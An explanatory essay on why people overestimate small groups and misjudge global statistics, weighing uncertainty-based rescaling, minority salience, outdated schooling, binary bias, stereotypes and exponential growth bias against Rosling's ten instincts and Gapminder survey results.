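Journalists and many political scientists have taken such guesses as signs of ignorance or prejudice. According to *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017), the usual explanations are that people overestimate groups they fear, groups the media cover heavily, or groups they often meet.

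There is some evidence that fear contributes to overestimates. In the 2016 experiment *Proximity under Threat*, participants who felt more threatened by immigration from Mexico gave larger estimates of the immigrant population when the researchers presented the border as weak, but smaller estimates when they presented it as strong. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered*, Rebecca Ponce de Leon and colleagues found that people overestimate the presence of groups whose values seem to threaten their own.

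People overestimate the size of their own groups too. In a YouGov survey, Black Americans estimated that 52 per cent of adults were Black, while other Americans said 39 per cent. The true figure was 12 per cent. First-generation immigrants put their own share at 40 per cent and everyone else put it at 31 per cent, when it was 14 per cent. Fear probably doesn't explain these answers, but contact might, since people know many members of their own group.

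Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, found some support for both contact and media coverage as explanations. They asked 866 Americans to estimate the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country. More than half guessed too high for the state and the country, and fewer did for the neighbourhood and the city. White respondents who had people of colour among their family, friends, colleagues or acquaintances were more likely to overestimate the local share. Such contact made almost no difference to overestimates of the national share, which were more likely among respondents who thought the news often covered people of colour.

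These are correlations, and someone who already thinks a minority is large may notice more news about it. People who often followed the news were also less likely to overestimate, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on media exposure.

Landy and colleagues object that explanations such as fear or news coverage each apply to only a few groups, whereas the errors follow the same pattern for almost all of them. For example, Americans told YouGov that 34 per cent of adults were left-handed, when 10 to 12 per cent are, even though left-handed people are not feared and are rarely in the news.

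### How does hedging produce both errors?

Suppose someone finds a new species of tree, and the first three they see are exceptionally tall. The species may be very tall on average, or these three may be unusually tall for it. A sensible person who knows how tall trees usually are would guess that the species' average height is between the height of these three and that of an ordinary tree.

Landy and colleagues think that people hedge when they are unsure how large a group is. Cambodian Americans, for example, make up about 0.07 per cent of the American population. Someone who has never knowingly met one might think of a figure close to zero, but then raise it because most groups that people ask about are larger, and because they could have met Cambodian Americans without realising it. Across many questions, this hedging makes guesses more accurate on average, but it makes them too high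 for very small groups and too low for very large ones. Landy and colleagues call it uncertainty-based rescaling.

Their formula uses odds instead of percentages. A share *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. Experiments suggest that people judge proportions on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), on which equal steps multiply or divide the odds by the same number. The step from 50 to 20 per cent is therefore about as large as the step from 20 to 6 per cent, because each divides the odds by about four. On this scale, the estimate is a weighted average:

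log-odds of estimate = γ × log-odds of true share + (1 − γ) × log-odds of prior

The prior is the share that the person would expect before knowing anything about the group. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is how much they rely on what they know about the group itself. If δ is the prior expressed as odds, the same formula for ordinary shares is

estimate = δ^(1−γ) × *p*^γ / (δ^(1−γ) × *p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ).

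A prior of 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of zero, so it drops out of the calculation. With a weight of 0.5, the estimated odds are the square root of the actual odds. A group of 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, whose square root is about 1 to 10, so the estimate is 9 per cent. A group of 80 per cent has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

YouGov's respondents were much further off than that, so they must have hedged more. A weight of 0.25, chosen here to fit their answers, comes close for most groups. Several of the figures below come from the table of YouGov's results in Navarro's *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025).

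| Group of American adults | True share | Average guess | Formula (weight 0.25, prior 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |
| Muslim | 1% | 27% | 24% |
| Jewish | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| Live in New York City | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Black | 12% | 41% | 38% |
| Own a gun | 32% | 54% | 45% |
| Christian | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Have read a book in the past year | 77% | 50% | 57% |
| Own a smartphone | 85% | 76% | 61% |
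| Finished high school | 89% | 65% | 63% |

The formula uses the same two numbers for every group and doesn't account for which groups are unpopular. Its predictions are furthest off for guns, books and smartphones, so those answers might need a special explanation. For example, people may have been more accurate about smartphones than the formula predicts because they see them everywhere.

The guesses aren't consistent with one another. The average guesses for Christians, atheists, Jews and Muslims add up to 148 per cent, though YouGov didn't ask people to make their answers total 100.

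### How well does the formula fit other surveys?

Landy and colleagues tested the formula on two large surveys. In 2014 Ipsos MORI asked 11,527 people in 14 countries about the size of groups in their own country, such as immigrants, Muslims and people over 65. Of the 98 average estimates, 95 were wrong in the direction that the formula predicts. The estimates were typically 17 percentage points from the truth but only 6 from the formula's predictions. In the European Social Survey, 38,339 people in 20 countries estimated the share of residents born abroad. Their estimates were typically 9 points from the truth and 5 from the formula's predictions.

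Respondents in every country in the Ipsos survey overestimated the share of immigrants, in some countries by a factor of eight. Yet most of these guesses were lower than the formula gives for groups of that size. Any special bias about immigrants would therefore seem to make people underestimate immigration compared with other things that are equally rare.

*Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that rescaling explained the errors far better than biases about particular groups did. People also made the same errors about things with no political meaning, such as the share of Americans who own a washing machine or have a valid passport.

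It is hard to tell hedging from bias in a single answer. Someone who says 27 per cent of Americans are Muslim may be hedging, with a weight of about 0.22 and a prior of 50 per cent, or may be quite certain and believe the odds are 37 times what they are. Brower and Landy (2018), in *Bias in the Self-Knowledge of Global Communities*, therefore added to the formula a bias factor that multiplies the odds before any hedging, and estimated it from answers in many countries. For Muslims and atheists they found little or no bias in most countries, and for immigrants they found none or a bias towards thinking them too rare. Hedging could not fully explain how much people underestimated the share of their compatriots who were obese or said they were happy. People overestimated access to computers, perhaps because the poll was online and everyone answering it had one.

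This does not mean that people know the true figures. The formula assumes for convenience that they do and that they hedge only when they answer, but the surveys did not show this. A weight of 0.25 means that most of the answer comes from the prior, and someone who hedges that much knows little more than which groups are large and which are small. Ignorance is therefore still a large part of the explanation, but it is ignorance about shares in general rather than a false belief about Muslims or immigrants in particular.

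### Does anyone really think that a fifth of adults are transgender?

Danielle Navarro, a former academic psychologist, argues that almost nobody does this. Suppose half of respondents know the true share of every group and the other half pick a random number between 0 and 100. The random answers average 50, so the overall average for a group of 1 per cent would be about 25 per cent, even though nobody hedged by moving their answer towards the middle. Mistakes on a scale with fixed ends have this effect because, for a small share, there is far more room to guess too high than too low, and for a large share the reverse is true.

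Navarro doesn't think people really answer this way, and the medians in the same survey support this view. If half of the respondents had known the true figure, the median guess (the one in the middle when all the answers are in order) would have been about 1 per cent. It was 12 per cent for transgender people and 20 per cent for Muslims, which is lower than the averages but still much too high.

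YouGov repeated the question in a survey of 3,906 Americans in 2025. Slightly less than half of the respondents who were given no extra information put the share of transgender adults at 5 per cent or more, so the median was below 5 per cent. A person with a prior of 50 per cent needs a weight of almost 0.6 or more to get from 0.6 per cent to an estimate that low, which is much less hedging than the averages suggest. The claim that Americans think one in five adults is transgender is based on an average, which a minority of very high guesses pulls up.

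The formula is supposed to describe individuals, so the best test is to give each person many questions. In *The psychophysics of society*, Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018) asked 400 Americans to estimate the size of 24 groups. Some were deliberately dull, such as people under 95 and people living east of the Mississippi. On average, participants overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half of the population and underestimated all ten that made up more than half. They thought about 83 per cent of Americans were over six months old, when 99.4 per cent are.

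Participants who scored lower on tests of numeracy or political knowledge hedged more, as we would expect if hedging comes from uncertainty. Education made no clear difference after accounting for those two scores. Someone typing random numbers would also seem to hedge a lot, but the results were the same without the roughly one in ten participants who failed an attention check.

The formula left much about individuals' estimates unexplained. Marghetis and colleagues write that it halved the typical error (the root-mean-square error), from 0.043 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. These can't be root-mean-square errors, which are never smaller than the average miss, because the average miss was 0.138 (13.8 percentage points). They are probably squared errors, in which case the typical error fell from about 21 points to about 13. That is a real improvement, but it leaves individual estimates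 far from the curve.

### Do minorities also stand out?

People hedge when they turn an impression into a number. In *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022), Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues argued that the impression is already wrong. Attention and memory favour unusual things, so people notice and remember members of a minority more than members of the majority.

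In some of the researchers' 12 experiments, participants looked at grids of 100 photographs of Black and white faces for two seconds each, then estimated the percentage of each group. According to Hot Air's *People think minority groups are bigger than they really are* (2022), when 25 per cent of the faces were Black, both Black and white participants estimated about 43 per cent. When 45 per cent were Black, white participants estimated 59 per cent and Black participants 56 per cent.

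*The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026), a letter responding to Guay and colleagues, uses these experiments to argue against rescaling. The formula is consistent with the 25 per cent result, since it gives 43 per cent with the same weight and prior that fitted YouGov's averages. But it gives 49 per cent for a true share of 45, and hedging towards 50 per cent cannot take an estimate past 50. To reach 59, participants would have to expect a typical minority to make up at least 59 per cent of the population, which contradicts the definition of a minority.

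The other argument comes from an experiment in which white faces were the minority, at 25 per cent of those on the screen. Participants overestimated their share, but by less than they overestimated the share of Black faces when those made up 25 per cent. If people only hedged, the two errors should be equal, unless people expected minorities to be larger than majorities.

Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) had already challenged this experiment in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*. The background was white, so dark faces stood out more than pale ones. When they repeated the experiment with 199 participants on white and on black backgrounds, the difference between the two kinds of face depended on the background. They got the same pattern with another 195 participants when they replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs. Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin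 (2022) defended their interpretation in *Reply to Gayet et al*, and they found the difference again in a replication they had registered in advance.

The discs make this difference weak evidence about how people see racial minorities. The same problem may affect the 45 per cent result. If dark faces are easier to see on a pale screen, people will overestimate their share even when it is nearly half. Still, Gayet and colleagues don't dispute that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, and they cite earlier work with marbles.

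Guay and colleagues don't seem to have replied in print. Kardosh and Sklar accept that both mechanisms probably contribute, and that rescaling alone may explain estimates of groups nobody notices, such as people living east of the Mississippi, so the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Attention also can't easily explain why people underestimate the share of Americans over six months old so much, since few adults pay such close attention to babies. Attention may matter more when people judge a crowd or a street they have seen than when they answer a question about a whole country.

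### Does a second number help?

YouGov's 2025 survey also happens to test Rosling's advice to compare numbers. YouGov told half of the respondents, before they guessed, that the United States has about 260 million adults. It added that 3 per cent of them would be 7.8 million people (about as many as live in Washington State) and that 20 per cent would be 52 million (about as many as live in California and Illinois together).

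This lowered people's guesses for large and small groups alike. The guesses for transgender people and gun owners became more accurate, but those for pet owners and car owners became less accurate, and the total error rose. One reason may be the size instinct, because 52 million people sounds like so many that respondents may have felt a fifth of the country was already an enormous group. Another may be anchoring, because respondents had just seen two low examples, 3 and 20 per cent. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It suggests that a single comparison can replace one error with another, and that people would need comparisons at both ends of the scale.

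### Can rescaling explain the Gapminder answers?

Several Gapminder questions ask for a share, and the correct answer is usually high. Hedging could therefore produce wrong answers that look like pessimism. The table applies the formula to four of these questions, using the weight of 0.25 and the prior of 50 per cent that fitted YouGov's averages.

| Question | True figure | Formula's estimate | Closest option | What people chose |
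|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85% | 61% | 50% | About 60% chose 50% |
| Vaccination | 88% | 62% | 50% | 45% chose 50%, 43% chose 20% |
| Girls finishing primary school | 63% | 53% | 60% (correct) | 7% chose 60% |
| Extreme poverty over 20 years | Fell from 29.5% to 9.1% | Fell from 45% to 36% | "Remained about the same" | 60% chose "almost doubled" |

The electricity answers fit this explanation well. Someone with a roughly correct impression of the figure who hedged too much would choose 50 per cent, which is wrong. If they gave their impression a weight above about 0.36, they would choose the right answer, so a modest difference in how much people hedge could decide whether they get it right.

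Hedging from 88 per cent towards 50 explains only half of the vaccination result. It can never produce an estimate below 50, so it can't explain why 43 per cent of people chose 20. To choose that option with the same weighting, someone would need a prior of about 18 per cent or less. A prior that low is a belief that most of the world's children go without things like vaccination, rather than a neutral expectation about shares in general.

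Hedging towards the middle explains the answers on girls' schooling least well, although people scored lowest on that question. The true figure is 63 per cent, so someone who hedged towards 50 would still choose 60. More than nine in ten people chose a lower option.

The poverty question is about a trend, and hedging can make a large change look small. Hedging raises a low share more than a middling one, so a fall of two-thirds shrinks to a fall of about a fifth, which is closer to "about the same" than to "almost halved". That may account for some of the nearly one-third of people who said nothing had changed. But hedging can't turn a fall into a rise. People would probably be less sure about 1997 than about 2017, so they would hedge more for the earlier year, which would make the fall look bigger.

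Rescaling offers a simpler explanation for one of the optimistic errors Gapminder found, people's low guesses for fossil fuels' share of the world's energy. The true share is 81 per cent, and the formula predicts a guess of 59 per cent without assuming that news about clean technology influenced people.

Hedging towards the middle explains Gapminder's pilot survey on individual countries much less well. The average guesses for Senegal ranged from 10 to 26 per cent, but the true figures are all above 60 per cent, so hedging towards the middle would have left every estimate above 50. Since respondents were roughly right about Western countries, they may have hedged towards what they expected of a poor country instead of towards 50 per cent. If that expectation was decades out of date, it would have pulled their guesses far below the true figures.

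## Why are beliefs about countries and populations out of date?

Someone who thinks a tenth of Senegal's babies get a vaccine may be picturing the Senegal of several decades ago. Rosling thinks such outdated beliefs persist because of four of the instincts he describes. People divide the world into rich and poor countries with a gap between them, treat all poor countries as alike, assume that countries never change, and expect trends to continue in a straight line. More simply, people may have learned facts at school that were true at the time and never learned the new ones.

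### Was the world ever divided in two?

Rosling objected to sorting countries into "developed" and "developing". Gapminder's *Income Levels* replaces the two labels with four levels of daily income. The population figures below come from Earthbound Report's *The four levels of global income* (2018), except the Level 1 figure, which is the remainder after subtracting the other three levels from a world population of about 7 billion.

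| Level | Income per person per day | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $2 | About 1 billion |
| 2 | $2 to $8 | 3 billion |
| 3 | $8 to $32 | 2 billion |
| 4 | Over $32 | 1 billion |

A person's income has to quadruple to move them from the bottom of Level 2 to the bottom of Level 3, where people begin to have tap water and electricity steady enough for a fridge. Five billion of the world's seven billion people live on the middle two income levels, and dividing the world into only rich and poor leaves them out.

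That picture used to be much closer to the truth. Gapminder's *Income Mountains*, a chart of how many people live on each income, shows a world split into two groups in 1975 and most people in the middle now. Child deaths fell fast in some of the countries on the poor side. According to the UNICEF figures that Rosling used in a 1995 lecture, which Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling list in their notes, deaths per 1,000 births fell between 1960 and 1993 from 292 to 38 in Saudi Arabia, from 181 to 63 in Brazil and from 105 to 17 in Malaysia.

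Around 1990, 56 per cent of the world's people lived in countries whose average income put them in the World Bank's low-income group, according to Gapminder. By 2015 the figure was 9 per cent. Of the 45 countries that were low-income at the start, 24 had moved up to the middle-income group, and 3.9 billion people now live in those 24. A student who learned in 1985 that most people lived in poor countries was taught correctly, but that belief was badly wrong 30 years later.

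These figures make the change look simpler than it was. When a country's average income rises a few dollars past the World Bank's limit, its whole population moves up an income group at once, including people who are no better off. Gapminder itself notes that in the African countries that became "middle income", such as Nigeria, the number of extremely poor people rose from roughly 70 million to 100 million. The middle-income group is also very broad. It held 76 per cent of the world's people, and its richest country could have 12 times the average income of its poorest.

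Ola Rosling drew the income chart by giving each country a single bell-shaped curve, so it can't show a country that is itself split into rich and poor. He describes the method in *Income Mountains Dataset* (Rosling, 2018), which he called a draft.

Dividing the world into two groups can still make sense alongside the four levels. The poverty line in rich countries is about $30 a day, near the top of Level 3, and by that standard one can fairly say that about one billion people are not poor and about six billion are. Earthbound Report likes the four levels but warns against thinking that people on Level 2 are no longer poor. Rosling's strongest point is that there is no gap between the groups and that people keep crossing any line drawn between them.

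### Did people learn the old facts at school?

If they did, the wrong answers on the Gapminder test should match the right answers of earlier decades. Some of them do.

| Question | Wrong answer | When it was roughly right |
|---|---|---|
| World life expectancy | 60 years | 1970s and 1980s |
| World life expectancy | 50 years | Mid-1950s to early 1960s |
| People with some access to electricity | 50% | Some time before 1990 |
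| People living in low-income countries | 60% | Around 1990 |
| Extreme poverty over the past 20 years | "Almost doubled" | Never since the data begin in 1981 |

The life expectancy answers best fit the idea that people still believe what they learned at school. In the 2017 survey, 63 per cent of respondents chose 50 or 60 years, and people in their forties and fifties would have learned 60 at school. But hardly any respondents can have learned 50 while it was still right, because the oldest people Ipsos MORI interviewed were 64 and had turned ten in about 1963.

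The electricity answers raise the same difficulty. Gapminder points out that reliable figures start in 1990, when about 71 per cent of people already had some access, so 80 per cent was the closest option then, as it is today. The six in ten respondents who chose 50 per cent would need to have learned that figure before 1990. A 25-year-old in 2017 wasn't born by then, though their teachers and textbooks might have been out of date.

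Outdated knowledge can't explain the poverty answers, because no accurate lesson could have taught most respondents that the share of people in extreme poverty had almost doubled. People could have combined an old fact they remembered (most of the world is poor) with a feeling that things are getting worse, which would come from negativity bias.

Better evidence would come from comparisons on which the two explanations disagree.

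| Comparison | If people remember old facts | If instincts cause the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Age groups in one survey | Each group's answers match the years when it was at school | All ages make similar errors |
| One generation, surveyed again 20 years later | It gives the same answers, which are now further from the truth | Its answers move as the world and the news change |
| Subjects that have got worse | People are too hopeful | People are too gloomy |
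| Schools that updated their textbooks and schools that didn't | Pupils with new books make fewer errors | The books make little difference |

A single survey broken down by age would be the cheapest of these, but it could mislead. Older people differ from younger ones in other ways, such as how much news they watch, and errors that young people learned from old textbooks would be wrongly attributed to instinct. Surveying the same generation twice would deal with the first problem, and comparing schools the second.

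There is a little evidence on subjects that have got worse. Childhood obesity has become more common, so people who remembered old facts should underestimate it, but Europeans overestimated it in Gapminder's 2019 health survey. This is only one result, but it suggests that school lessons can't be the whole explanation. The overestimate needn't involve instincts either, since obesity has been in the news a great deal and that could explain it.

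### Do all countries outside the West look the same?

If the generalization instinct is at work, people should make similar guesses for very different countries. The closest thing to a test is Gapminder's pilot survey, which collected about 60,000 answers on 197 countries. For vaccination, schooling and electricity, Gapminder calculated how far the average guess was above or below the official figure, as a percentage of that figure. It then averaged the three results to give each country a score. Senegal's results were −90, −74 and −61 per cent, so its score was −75.

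People underestimated countries outside the West by 52 per cent on average. They judged every Western country except Portugal more accurately than any non-Western country, and Gapminder thinks the result for Portugal was probably a fluke of the small samples.

People may not need to know much to be right about the West, however. Nearly everyone in Norway or Canada has electricity and goes to primary school, so a person who assumes that rich countries have everything will be almost exactly right. Nobody can guess much too high, either, when the true figure is 99 per cent. People may have had two pictures, one of countries like Norway and another of countries like the poorest they had heard of, and used the second for every country outside the West.

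If people were relying on old knowledge about particular countries, their errors would be largest for the countries that had changed most since they left school and small for those that had changed little. Gapminder reports that the same misconception covers 90 per cent of humanity, which seems more like people applying one picture to all countries. The errors could still vary with the speed of progress within that 90 per cent. Comparing the average guesses with official figures for, say, 1980 would show which countries people still picture as they were then. The samples are too small to do this for single countries but large enough for groups of 20 or 30 countries.

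The destiny instinct would explain why outdated beliefs last, and Gapminder blames it for the belief that low-income countries stay poor. But someone who has never heard that Malaysia became richer will give the same answer as someone who believes it couldn't have. A question about the future would distinguish them, because only the person who thinks countries can't change should expect today's poorest countries to stay poor for the next 50 years.

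### Why do people sort things into two groups?

Psychologists have tested the habit of sorting in laboratory experiments, where participants have no old facts to remember. In *The Binary Bias* (2018), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil proposed that people summarise a range of evidence by sorting it into two categories and then comparing how much falls into each.

*Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes six studies by Fisher and Keil. In one, 605 people each read 17 claims on a single topic, for example that a group of scientists had found a new medicine makes hunger twice as likely, or four times less likely, and then rated their overall impression. Fisher and Keil calculated an "imbalance score" for each set by subtracting the number of negative claims from the number of positive ones, whatever their strength. This score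 was associated with people's ratings.

The shortcut can lead people to the wrong conclusion. Suppose five studies find that the medicine doubles the chance of hunger and four find that it cuts the chance to a quarter. The shortcut gives a score of 5 − 4 = +1, which favours more hunger. But five doublings multiply the chance by 32 and four quarterings divide it by 256, so overall the evidence favours less hunger. People made the same kind of error with bar charts, pie charts, menu prices and the carbon dioxide output of factories.

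This is decent support for part of the gap instinct. People who lump together a dish that costs slightly more than average and one that costs three times as much might also lump together a family on $3 a day and a family on $28. But participants had all the data in front of them, while hardly anyone has seen a list of the world's incomes. The experiments also can't explain why people draw the line around the West, or why their picture of the poor side is out of date.

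### Do stereotypes exaggerate real differences?

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory of how people see groups as more different than they are. It builds on Tversky and Kahneman's representativeness heuristic. When people think about a group, they first think of traits that are more common in that group than in some comparison group, even if those traits are rare in both. They then overestimate how common the traits are. Their stereotypes therefore contain what the economists call a "kernel of truth", a real difference that people exaggerate.

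The theory measures how typical a trait seems by dividing its share in the group by its share in the comparison group. In one version, the share that people believe is proportional to

true share × (share in the group ÷ share in the comparison group)^θ,

where θ says how strongly the heuristic distorts the belief. At θ = 0, people believe the truth. Bordalo and colleagues illustrate the idea with the ages of people in Florida, which Americans think of as a state full of pensioners. The last column applies the formula with θ = 2, a value chosen here only to show the effect.

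| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 18% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 27% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 29% |

The two populations overlap by 95 per cent (the sum of the smaller figure in each row). Yet the over-65s, who are actually the smallest of Florida's four age groups, are the largest in the distorted version.

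To test whether the comparison group matters, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. The girls wore 13 purple T-shirts and 12 green ones. Some participants saw boys in the same mixture of colours, while others saw boys wearing blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green. The girls' shirts were the same in both pictures, but 46 per cent of participants thought that the less common colour was the most common when the boys wore blue, compared with 35 per cent when the boys wore green.

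The effect is modest and didn't appear every time. It went in the expected direction in five of six samples in similar experiments with other objects, but in only three of five in a variant with ordered categories.

The theory did better on political beliefs, where people exaggerated the difference between American liberals and conservatives in 109 of 111 comparisons. In 66 of the 111, though, Bordalo and colleagues compared where respondents placed the Democratic and Republican parties on a scale with the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives. The parties may really be further apart than their voters. The other 45 avoid this problem because respondents judged a "typical" liberal or conservative, and the exaggeration was about as large.

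On this theory, a Briton who compares Senegal with Britain thinks of what Senegal lacks and exaggerates it. Comparing Senegal with its neighbours should bring other things to mind, just as people think of the Irish as red-haired when comparing them with other Europeans but as Catholic when comparing them with Scots. An experimenter could easily test this by changing which country people judge just before Senegal. But the theory assumes that people have the true figures in memory and distort them only when recalling them. That is plausible for T-shirts they saw a minute ago, but much less so for Senegalese vaccination rates. If people remember a figure from 1980, they may be exaggerating a difference that was already out of date.

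### Why will the population grow if the number of children doesn't?

Rosling's best example for the straight-line instinct is population. In Gapminder's 2019 survey, people wrongly believed that the number of young children kept rising, which seems to follow from population growth. But the population can grow while the number of children stays the same, as the table shows for a simplified world of 7 billion people in which 2 billion children are born every 15 years and everyone dies at 75.

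| Age | Now (billions) | In 15 years | In 30 years | In 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15–29 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30–44 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 45–59 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 60–74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The number of children stays the same, but the population grows by 3 billion because large generations grow up and replace small ones. After 45 years, every age group is as large as the youngest, and growth stops.

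The UN's forecast from 2017, the one behind the quiz, follows the same logic. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling attribute 69 per cent of the expected growth to 2.5 billion more adults under 75, 30 per cent to 1.1 billion more people aged 75 or over, and 1 per cent to children. (They give the number of extra children as 0.37 billion, but 1 per cent of the total is about 0.037 billion, so a zero has gone missing.)

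Since then the UN has lowered its forecast. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports the latest forecast, from July 2024, in which the population rises from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to about 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. One reason is low fertility in China, whose population the UN expects to shrink from 1.4 billion to 633 million, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). The UN also expects people aged 65 and over to outnumber those under 18 by the late 2070s.

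Rosling called the moment when the number of children stops growing "peak child". In 2017 the UN expected it in 2057. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data writes that it has already happened, with the number of under-fives peaking in 2017 and the number of under-15s in 2021. So the quiz's answer, 2 billion children in 2100, is still the closest of the three options, and Rosling was if anything too cautious. Such forecasts depend on births staying low. Gapminder, which wrote the quiz, points out that nobody can know whether they will, but the question asks only what the UN expects.

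People can get this question wrong without extending a trend line. Suppose someone has heard that the population will grow by almost half by 2100 and assumes that the proportion of children will stay the same. Children were 26 per cent of the population in 2017, and 26 per cent of the 11.2 billion people projected for 2100 is 2.9 billion. This person would choose the wrong option, 3 billion, because they don't know that the world's population is ageing.

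Another Gapminder question is a better test of straight-line thinking. By 1990, 17 countries had had a woman as head of state or government. The question is how many had by 2019, and the options are 29, 53 and 76. It took 38 years to reach 17, and at that pace another 13 countries would have followed by 2019, making 30. A person who extends the old trend will therefore choose 29, but the correct answer is 76.

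### Do people see exponential growth as a straight line?

A straight-line projection underestimates growth that speeds up. Teichman and Zamir (2022) cite the story of a chessboard with one grain on the first square and double the previous number on each square after that. The 64 squares hold more than 18 quintillion grains. Someone who saw one grain on the first square and two on the second, and assumed that each square would hold one more than the last, would expect a total of 2,080.

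Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In the classic 1975 study, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew this way. Teichman and Zamir report that 90 per cent of participants gave estimates below half of the correct answer, and two-thirds below a tenth of it.

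Those figures make people sound hopeless partly because a moderate mistake about a growth rate compounds into a huge one about the result. If a quantity doubles at each step and someone thinks it grows by 60 per cent, their estimate will be 80 per cent of the true figure after one step and about 11 per cent (0.8^10) after ten.

Wagenaar's later experiments with Han Timmers revealed a flaw in the task. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, they showed people series that fell instead of rising. The errors were much smaller, and about a quarter of participants gave statistically correct answers when they saw numbers instead of graphs. People also differed a lot in their sensitivity to the rate of growth, which the earlier results had hidden. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that continuing a rising series is so hard that nearly everyone fails, so the original task could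 not distinguish people with a good sense of growth from people with none.

The model from the 1975 study is also hard to believe as a general description. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a follow-up by the same two psychologists, reports that when a series grows by a factor of e^*b* at each step, people behave as if it grew by a factor of α × e^(β*b*), with α at about 1 and β typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would continue the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 as if it grew by 15 per cent a step, and expect about 18 next. A straight line through the last two numbers gives 24. These participants therefore fell short of even the straight line, which doesn't match the usual definition of the bias as a tendency to treat exponential growth as linear.

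More recent studies have found a smaller error that does match it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study in which people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and people underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones, so people aren't simply cautious about extending any trend. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

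Exponential growth bias may also help keep beliefs about countries out of date. If incomes in a country grow by 5 per cent a year for 30 years, they end up 4.3 times as high, enough to take a family from the bottom of Level 2 to the bottom of Level 3. Someone who adds 5 per cent of the original income each year expects them to be 2.5 times as high, which would leave the family on Level 2. The bias can only affect people who have some idea of the growth rate, though, so it doesn't explain the outdated beliefs of someone who last heard about Malaysia in 1975.

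## How well do the ten instincts match research on judgement?

Most of Rosling's ten instincts resemble a bias that psychologists have measured, but the matching involves some guesswork. According to Behavioral Scientist's *There Is More to Behavioral Economics Than Biases and Fallacies*, researchers have never agreed on how broadly to define a bias or on how the many biases relate to one another. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling mention that English Wikipedia listed 186 biases, so another reader could reasonably match some of the instincts to different ones.

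In the table, "strong" means that several studies have found a habit much like the one Rosling describes. "Mixed" means that studies have produced conflicting results, or that they found the habit in conditions unlike those in which people form beliefs about the world. "Thin" means that no measured bias closely resembles the habit, or that a simpler explanation works equally well.

| Instinct | Nearest measured bias | Support | Main reason |
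|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Binary bias (sorting a range into two groups) | Mixed | People did this with the data in front of them, but the experiments didn't involve countries |
| Negativity | Negativity bias | Strong | Many studies find it, though its effect on clicks is small |
| Straight line | Exponential growth bias | Strong | People regularly underestimate growth that speeds up |
| Fear | Availability heuristic | Mixed | Deaths among people they knew predicted students' judgements better than dread did |
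| Size | Uncertainty-based rescaling | Thin | It explains bad guesses about shares without any awe of big numbers |
| Generalization | Exaggerated stereotypes | Mixed | Clear for political groups, less reliable in laboratory tests |
| Destiny | Essentialism (believing that groups have a fixed nature) | Thin | Out-of-date knowledge leads to the same answers |
| Single perspective | Overconfidence in one theory | Mixed | The evidence comes mainly from expert forecasters |
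| Blame | Correspondence bias | Mixed | It affects explanations more than facts |
| Urgency | Effects of time pressure | Thin | The experiments set deadlines, while Rosling describes a feeling |

A strong rating doesn't mean that the habit explains the quiz answers. For example, someone who knew that poverty was falling in the 1990s and extended that trend in a straight line would have got the poverty question right.

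### Do people blame individuals too quickly?

Rosling's best example of the blame instinct is blaming smugglers who use unsafe boats when refugees drown in the Mediterranean. Refugees could fly to Europe for less than many smugglers charge, but a 2001 European Union directive makes airlines pay to return anyone whom a country refuses to admit, so airlines turn away people without visas. EU rules also let governments confiscate smugglers' boats, which gives smugglers a reason to use boats they can afford to lose. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling contrast this with the Second World War, when Sweden didn't confiscate the boats that carried 7,220 Danish Jews to safety.

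The closest bias in psychology is the correspondence bias, also known as the fundamental attribution error. It is the tendency to explain what people do by their character and make too little allowance for their situation. In a 1995 review, Gilbert and Malone compared judging a person to judging a balloon. If a balloon rises quickly in a light wind, an observer can subtract the effect of the wind and conclude that the balloon contains helium. People who commit the error don't make the same adjustment for a person's situation.

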